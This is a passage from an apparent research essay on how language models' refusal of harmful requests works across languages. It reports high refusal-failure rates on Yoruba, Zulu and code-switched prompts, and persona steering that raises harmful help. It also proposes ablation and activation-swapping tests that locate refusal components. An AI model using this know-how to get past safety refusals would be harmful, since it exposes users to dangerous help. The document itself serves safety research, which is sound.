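Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 100 per cent of the time on fully translated Yoruba prompts and 82 per cent of the time on code-switched ones. In Zulu, the failure rates were 97 and 85 per cent. If Llama did reply in English, a faulty mechanism for writing Yoruba or Zulu refusals cannot explain most of these failures. The model probably did not recognise the harmful words. Ifebi and colleagues instead attribute the effect of code-switching to disrupted routing by language, but did not measure that routing.

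Their activation measurements also point to early failures in the lowest-resource languages. They trained linear classifiers to detect harmful prompts in each language. In languages with more data, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, but in Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the late layers. They labelled most failures as mixed, with weak harm and refusal signals, and found no language in which a strong harm signal failed to produce a refusal signal.

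One result from Ifebi and colleagues could be evidence of a language-specific link between the harm and refusal signals. If the models turned harm into refusal the same way in every language, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Across the 18 languages, the correlation was positive in Qwen2.5-7B (0.53) but strongly negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya-Expanse-8B (−0.79). However, differences between languages in the overall size of activations could also affect both signals. Because Ifebi and colleagues did not change any activations, they cannot show which signal, if either, caused the models to comply.

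### A shared decision with local output

Most of these findings are compatible with a shared refusal direction. The middle layers may determine whether the model refuses, regardless of language, while later layers produce the wording. That would explain the different experts in the last layer, the features that encode Hindi and the heads that matter only for Bengali. The steering results in Sarvam-30B fit this account, as do the experiments in which removing the English direction stopped refusal in other languages.

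Research on a different behaviour shows that directions can differ between languages and still have similar effects. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a direction that separates Qwen3-32B's usual assistant behaviour from role-playing, in 31 languages. The cosine with English ranged from 0.91 in Spanish to 0.38 in Swahili. Noise does not explain the low value, because repeated extractions had cosines of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. Correcting for reliability raises the Swahili value only to

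0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

Yoo and colleagues then steered the model in nine languages while it responded to harmful requests wrapped in a role-play. Without steering, it gave harmful help 51 per cent of the time. Steering towards the assistant persona lowered this to 23 per cent, and each language's own direction worked about as well as the English one. Steering away from the persona raised it to 58 per cent, and each language's own direction produced on average 2.1 points more harmful help than the English one. This difference is small in absolute terms, but it is about 30 per cent of the total rise. The part shared across languages accounts for most of the effect of steering towards the persona, while a language-specific part may contribute noticeably to the effect of steering away from it.

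The defenders' reply protects claim 3, that the English direction works in other languages, but not claim 6, that no other direction or mechanism controls refusal. If disabling a late component makes a model give useful answers to harmful Hindi prompts, that component controls refusal in Hindi, wherever the decision took place. The reply also can't be tested if its defenders call every local component "output" after seeing the results, so they need to say beforehand what disabling an output component should do.

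### Disabling and swapping components

A simple first test requires no access to activations. A researcher gives the model harmful prompts in English or Hindi and asks for replies in English or Hindi, covering all four combinations. If refusal depends mainly on the language of the prompt, the weakness is probably in recognising harm. If it depends mainly on the language of the reply, the later stages deserve more attention. Harmless prompts would show whether the model can follow the instruction about language.

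The researcher selects a component using one set of Hindi prompts, then tests it by disabling it on new prompts. As with directional ablation, setting the component to its average value on harmless Hindi prompts is safer than setting it to zero. The researcher should distinguish between refusals, useful answers and garbled text in the results. The table below shows what to expect from components with different functions.

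| Function of the component | Harmful Hindi prompts | Harmless Hindi prompts | Harmful English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared decision to refuse | Useful answers | No change | Useful answers |
| Decision to refuse in Hindi only | Useful answers | No change | Still refused |
| Wording of Hindi refusals | Odd refusals, or refusals in English | No change | Still refused |
| Writing Hindi in general | Garbled text or another language | Garbled text or another language | Still refused |
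| No role in refusal | Still refused | No change | Still refused |

A feature that predicts refusal only because of how someone trained the autoencoder belongs in the last row. To detect this, the researcher could train a second autoencoder on a balanced mixture of languages and check whether a similar feature appears. The researcher could also disable random features that are equally active, and features that encode Hindi but not safety, which would show how much of any effect comes from general damage to the model.

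If a component fits the second row, the researcher should also measure activations along the shared refusal direction in later layers. If disabling the component lowers these activations, the component is a local input to the shared decision. If they stay high and the model still answers, the component acts after the shared decision or separately from it, which would be much harder to reconcile with the single-direction account.

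Swapping a component's value between prompts tests what information the component carries. The researcher records the value on a harmful English prompt and inserts it while the model processes the Hindi translation, then repeats the swap with the value from a harmless English prompt. If only the value from the harmful prompt makes the model refuse more often, and the replies stay in fluent Hindi, the component carries information that affects the decision to refuse. If both values turn the reply into English, the component carries information about the language. The Vietnamese and Chinese swap in Qwen did not include a value from a harmless prompt, so it could not separate these effects.

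A lack of effect is less informative, because another component may take over when one is disabled. Disabling several Hindi-specific components together would test for such backups, but it would also be more likely to damage the model's Hindi. The checks on harmless prompts therefore matter more as more components are disabled.
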